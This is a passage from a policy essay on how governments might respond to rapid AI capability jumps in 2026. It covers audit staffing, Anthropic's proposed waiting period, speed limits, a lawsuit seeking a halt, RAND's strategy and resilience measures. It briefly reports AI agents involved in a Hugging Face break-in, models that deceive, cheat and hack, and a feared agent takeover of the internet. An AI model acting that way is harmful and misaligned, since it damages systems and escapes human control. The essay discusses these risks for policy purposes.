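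Finding those inspectors may be the hardest part. Apollo Research is sending six people to study one broad question at one company. Four such teams at each of five companies would require 120 people. A government could easily afford them, but AI companies compete for the same experts. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team.

AI could do some of the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which involved about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to get through them. It also had to ask OpenAI, the company under investigation, to raise METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. According to Gioino, Chan called the AI tools the investigators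 used "super, super unreliable".

An audit agency would therefore need its own computing power and people who can tell when an AI tool has misread the evidence. Training those people would probably take longer than the five and a half months left after the first alarm, so a government would have to start before any alarm went off.

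## Whether to slow the jumps down or prepare to absorb them

Early warning of a jump in AI capabilities is of little use to a government that has not decided how to respond. It could try to slow the jumps down, stop them altogether or prepare to live with them. It could also put off the choice and pay to keep all three options open. By December 2026 each of these positions had serious supporters, and those who wanted a slowdown included some heads of the companies that would have to slow down.

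### The case for pacing

Chan and colleagues propose measures to restrain an intelligence explosion, including a limit on how fast capabilities may grow and safety requirements a company must meet to continue development. Governments would activate these measures as evidence came in, which makes sense for a problem that may never arise.

People in the industry call deliberate slowing "pacing", and its most prominent advocate is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions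 of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Models can now deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. He argues that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This is a good argument, since the value of a delay depends on what people can do with it.

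A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November and outlined a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded auditors. The government could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. The law would also set a speed limit, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

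Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January.

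### What a 60-day wait would do to monthly jumps

Suppose a company takes one month to build each new model, and each model does all the research for the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days after each model would lengthen the cycle to three or four months, so a government would face three or four jumps a year instead of twelve. If it took nine months to respond to each jump, it would be working on two or three responses at once instead of nine.

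But the company would keep working during the wait, using the last model that had completed its own wait. It could still finish a new model every month, though each would be based on research by an older model, so the wait sets no minimum time between jumps.

How much the wait slows research depends on how much worse the older model is. A 60-day-old model is two months behind at today's pace, but at twelve times that pace it would be behind by what is now two years of progress. The wait therefore slows research only a little at first, but more as research accelerates. Like the minimum training time that Ord describes, it would also keep the pace from rising towards infinity.

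In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, with the same inputs as before, progress becomes twelve times as fast 17 months after full automation. A 60-day wait extends that to almost three and a half years. Software would by then have to be roughly ten million times as efficient, instead of about 600 times, and it might well hit some limit first. This calculation exaggerates the effect of the wait because it assumes that research depends entirely on AI labour and that every software improvement has to wait, even one that only lets the old model run more cheaply.

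More detailed forecasts give much shorter delays. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both use a model from the AI Futures Project.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
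|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for the first two delays) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The two forecasts come from the same model, so they are hardly independent, and Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain. Still, they suggest that the 60-day version would fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic's six-week training delay does even less in this model, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The training delay could still help, because if 100 engineers spend six weeks on alignment and security, the next model may be safer even if it arrives at almost the same time.

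The sixty-day wait restricts only how a company uses a new model in its own research, so by itself it would not prevent a public release on the first day. If the model can hack into hospitals, they are in danger as soon as criminals get it. The wait is also shorter than the response to Mythos, which took at least three months.

To enforce a delay, an auditor must be able to identify the exact model version it covers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a short digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor. Nobody could then use that version for anything but safety tests until a waiting period had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if a developer needed a new model to stop a harmful one. Developers could keep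 training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

### Limiting the pace directly

A limit on monthly progress would control how often the jumps come more directly than a wait would. Ord lists such speed limits among the possible restrictions on self-improvement, along with enforced pauses when models reach particular capability levels. A Mythos-level moment is a gain of about seven months on the 2026 trend. If the law allowed two months of progress at the 2026 pace in each calendar month, a company could pull ahead of the trend by only one month each calendar month, and a jump of that size would take seven months to build up. With a limit of three months, it would take three and a half.

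To enforce such a limit, a government would have to measure progress far better than anyone can now. METR's interval for Anthropic's speed-up was so wide that nobody could have confidently said whether the company was breaking a limit of two. A limit on overall progress could also miss a jump in one domain. Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend in hacking but close to it in general, so such a limit would probably have allowed it.

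Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, has suggested perplexity as a common measure for those limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. An auditor could test every company's models on the same secret text. But training after the main run can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity might push companies towards that kind of training.

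Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips, but a rule that ties progress to safety requires judging whether a model is safe enough, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. A limit on computing power would be cruder, though, because better software gets more out of the same chips. If software became twice as efficient every month, regulators would have to halve the limit every month to hold research effort steady.

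### Companies that write their own rules

Anthropic chose the length of its own wait, and several critics consider it far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to a car approaching a cliff in thick fog. He says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of self-improvement and the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days at most.

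Scientific American reports that warnings about self-improvement can also look like business strategy to some sceptics. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train". Investors might like to hear that a company's product is powerful enough to need restraint, and the second essay came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

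In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei describes as a "race to the top". In such a race, a successful company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. The strategy works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the safety gains don't justify that speedup, because what Anthropic regards as the top is still woefully inadequate.

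Amodei's reply is essentially that voluntary steps are a beginning and the law should take over. He wants any federal law to leave states free in most areas to set stricter safety rules, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. A company that only wanted favourable rules would be unlikely to ask for these, though it risks little by asking until a legislature agrees. Companies also have an honest reason to want a law, because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

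### The case for stopping

On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). One of the four, the consumer group Public Citizen, announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

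The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. The plaintiffs make good use of the executives' own warnings. They could reasonably argue that if a carmaker said its next model might kill everyone, nobody would let it keep building the car just because a competitor was doing the same.

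A case built on warnings about the future may have trouble in court because the judge would have to decide how dangerous unreleased models are when experts disagree. Even if the plaintiffs won, an order against five American companies would not bind anyone in China. But even without winning outright, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal documents if the case gets far enough, and these could reveal more about the speed of AI research than the companies have published.

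Some technical experts, including Paul Christiano, also want a halt. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants the government to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

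Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right about the time needed, a slowdown in one country is not enough, and the United States needs an international deal.

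The China argument is strong against a long halt in the United States alone, but much weaker against a 60-day wait. In the AI Futures model, the wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and the US government has other ways to protect its lead. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security, and argues that the country is in a position to take reasonable precautions.

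A deal with China would need verification, since each side would fear the other was continuing in secret. A complete halt to large training runs might be easier to check than a speed limit, because inspectors would only have to confirm that no such run was happening. To check a speed limit, they would have to closely examine each side's best models, which neither government would welcome. But a halt that covered all AI research would be much harder to verify, because small experiments need few chips and AI agents could do much of the research on computers that also serve ordinary customers.

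A halt would also delay the benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later, and a delay would hurt people in that position. Companies could partly make up for this by continuing to use their existing models, which can do a good deal of useful science. The delay may also be small compared with the gain. If an explosion would bring a cure ten years early, a one-year pause would still bring it nine years early. Neither point helps someone who dies in the year of the pause, so supporters of a halt have to argue that the danger it avoids justifies that loss.

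### RAND's case for keeping options open

The research organisation RAND advises the United States not to commit itself yet. According to Clark's summary of the report, RAND considers seven strategies, ranging from a verifiable worldwide halt above certain thresholds to acceleration in the hope that competition will produce safe AI as a by-product. In between, the United States might develop superintelligence jointly with China, or rely on voluntary commitments and staged releases. The grimmest strategy, for a world in which everything else has failed, is to build self-sufficient settlements that could survive AI-enabled attacks.

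The best strategy depends on five things that nobody knows. RAND asks how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one actor could gain a decisive lead, and whether governments could suppress dangerous AI projects. For example, buying time and building defences makes sense if the danger is close, but the case for speed is stronger if it is distant or if people would be in more danger without advanced AI.

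RAND therefore recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy of spending money now so the country can still choose later. The money would go to AI safety, tools for checking whether other countries keep their agreements, regulators with expertise, reform of the national security institutions, and emergency plans. Clark thinks American policy mostly resembles the acceleration strategy. He compares it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

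This is sensible advice for a government that has time, but an option can disappear while officials study it. In the growth model, the pace goes from doubled to monthly jumps in less than eight months, and a treaty would almost certainly take longer. Supporters of RAND's strategy could reply that it is meant to shorten the later steps. If inspectors already have a tested method for checking data centres, for instance, diplomats can begin with the terms of the deal. But that works only if the government pays for the preparation. A government could easily praise flexibility, spend very little and end up with the acceleration strategy by default.

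The same spending would help with most of the other strategies. Pacing, a halt and joint development all require people who can measure AI progress and verify what companies and countries are doing, so this part of RAND's advice is easier to accept than its refusal to choose among them.

### Absorbing the jumps

People who think nobody can or should slow AI down can still try to make each jump less harmful. Resilience is attractive mainly because it requires no agreement with China and no forecast of when an explosion will start. A hospital that can restore its records after an attack is better off whether or not the attacker used AI.

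Staged access for defenders has the best record of these measures. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations about two months' head start. A law could require a similar head start for models that pass a danger threshold. If jumps came monthly, defenders would then usually be working with two unreleased models at once, and the public would be two jumps behind. Staged access delays only the public release, so companies could keep accelerating internally. But it would fit well with Amodei's 60-day wait, since defenders could use that time to prepare.

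A head start is only useful if defenders can act on it, and after Mythos the maintainers of open-source software could not keep up with Anthropic's reports. Governments could pay more of these maintainers, fund shared test systems so maintainers can check fixes quickly, and help hospitals and water companies replace equipment that no longer gets updates.

Biosecurity takes longer, because no government can build a vaccine factory or train its staff in the weeks between two jumps. The most useful measures are therefore ones that work against threats nobody has identified yet, such as stockpiling good masks, cleaning indoor air, and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes pacing as a possible way to gain time for such work, including better security around biological laboratories.

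Measures for workers could be automatic. A legislature could decide now, for example, that unemployment payments last longer and money for retraining increases whenever joblessness rises by a set amount, so that it would not have to debate each jump. Nobody knows which jobs a series of jumps would affect, so cash is safer than courses for particular occupations. If AI replaced most workers within a year or two, neither cash nor retraining would be enough.

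Government also needs to prepare, partly because an agency that first tries an AI tool during a crisis will not know when to distrust it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that officials build and test AI tools for advice and negotiation early, remove rules that make it needlessly hard to use advanced AI in government, and raise awareness so that decision-makers need less time to learn the subject later.

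Even when well funded, resilience works best against harms that an institution can survive and repair, such as fraud, outages and most cyberattacks. It offers much less protection against an engineered pandemic, and almost none against a loss of control over AI systems that can outthink the people responding to them. If those dangers are real, a government also needs some way to slow the jumps down. But a slowdown only delays the problem by a few months unless people use the time to strengthen hospitals, software or alignment. The two approaches therefore work better together than alone, and they compete mainly for the attention of a few experts.

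### Where governments stood in early December

No government had adopted a speed limit, a mandatory wait or a halt. President Trump had so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though Swenson reports that he was open to more guardrails. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the voluntary testing scheme under his June order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. The White House had also published an Accord on Super Intelligence that, according to Amodei, called for industry-wide steps similar to embedded auditing. It had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not slow AI development but could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

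Congress had not regulated the technology. Democrats won back control in the November elections and stressed the need for rules, but the new Congress would not sit until January 2027, and any law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. California was already implementing its own law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

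The most visible international document was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading AI powers, the agreement cannot set the pace of AI, though the promised alerts could still help smaller countries learn about a jump sooner. Two weeks after the Paris Call, the UN secretary-general asked for a global framework within a year.

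By then, the companies were saying more about limits than most governments were. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that the company must keep building smarter AI. Sam Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* doubts that the frontier developers will easily agree on how to pace themselves. The most concrete limit any of them had accepted was Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Anthropic could drop at any time.
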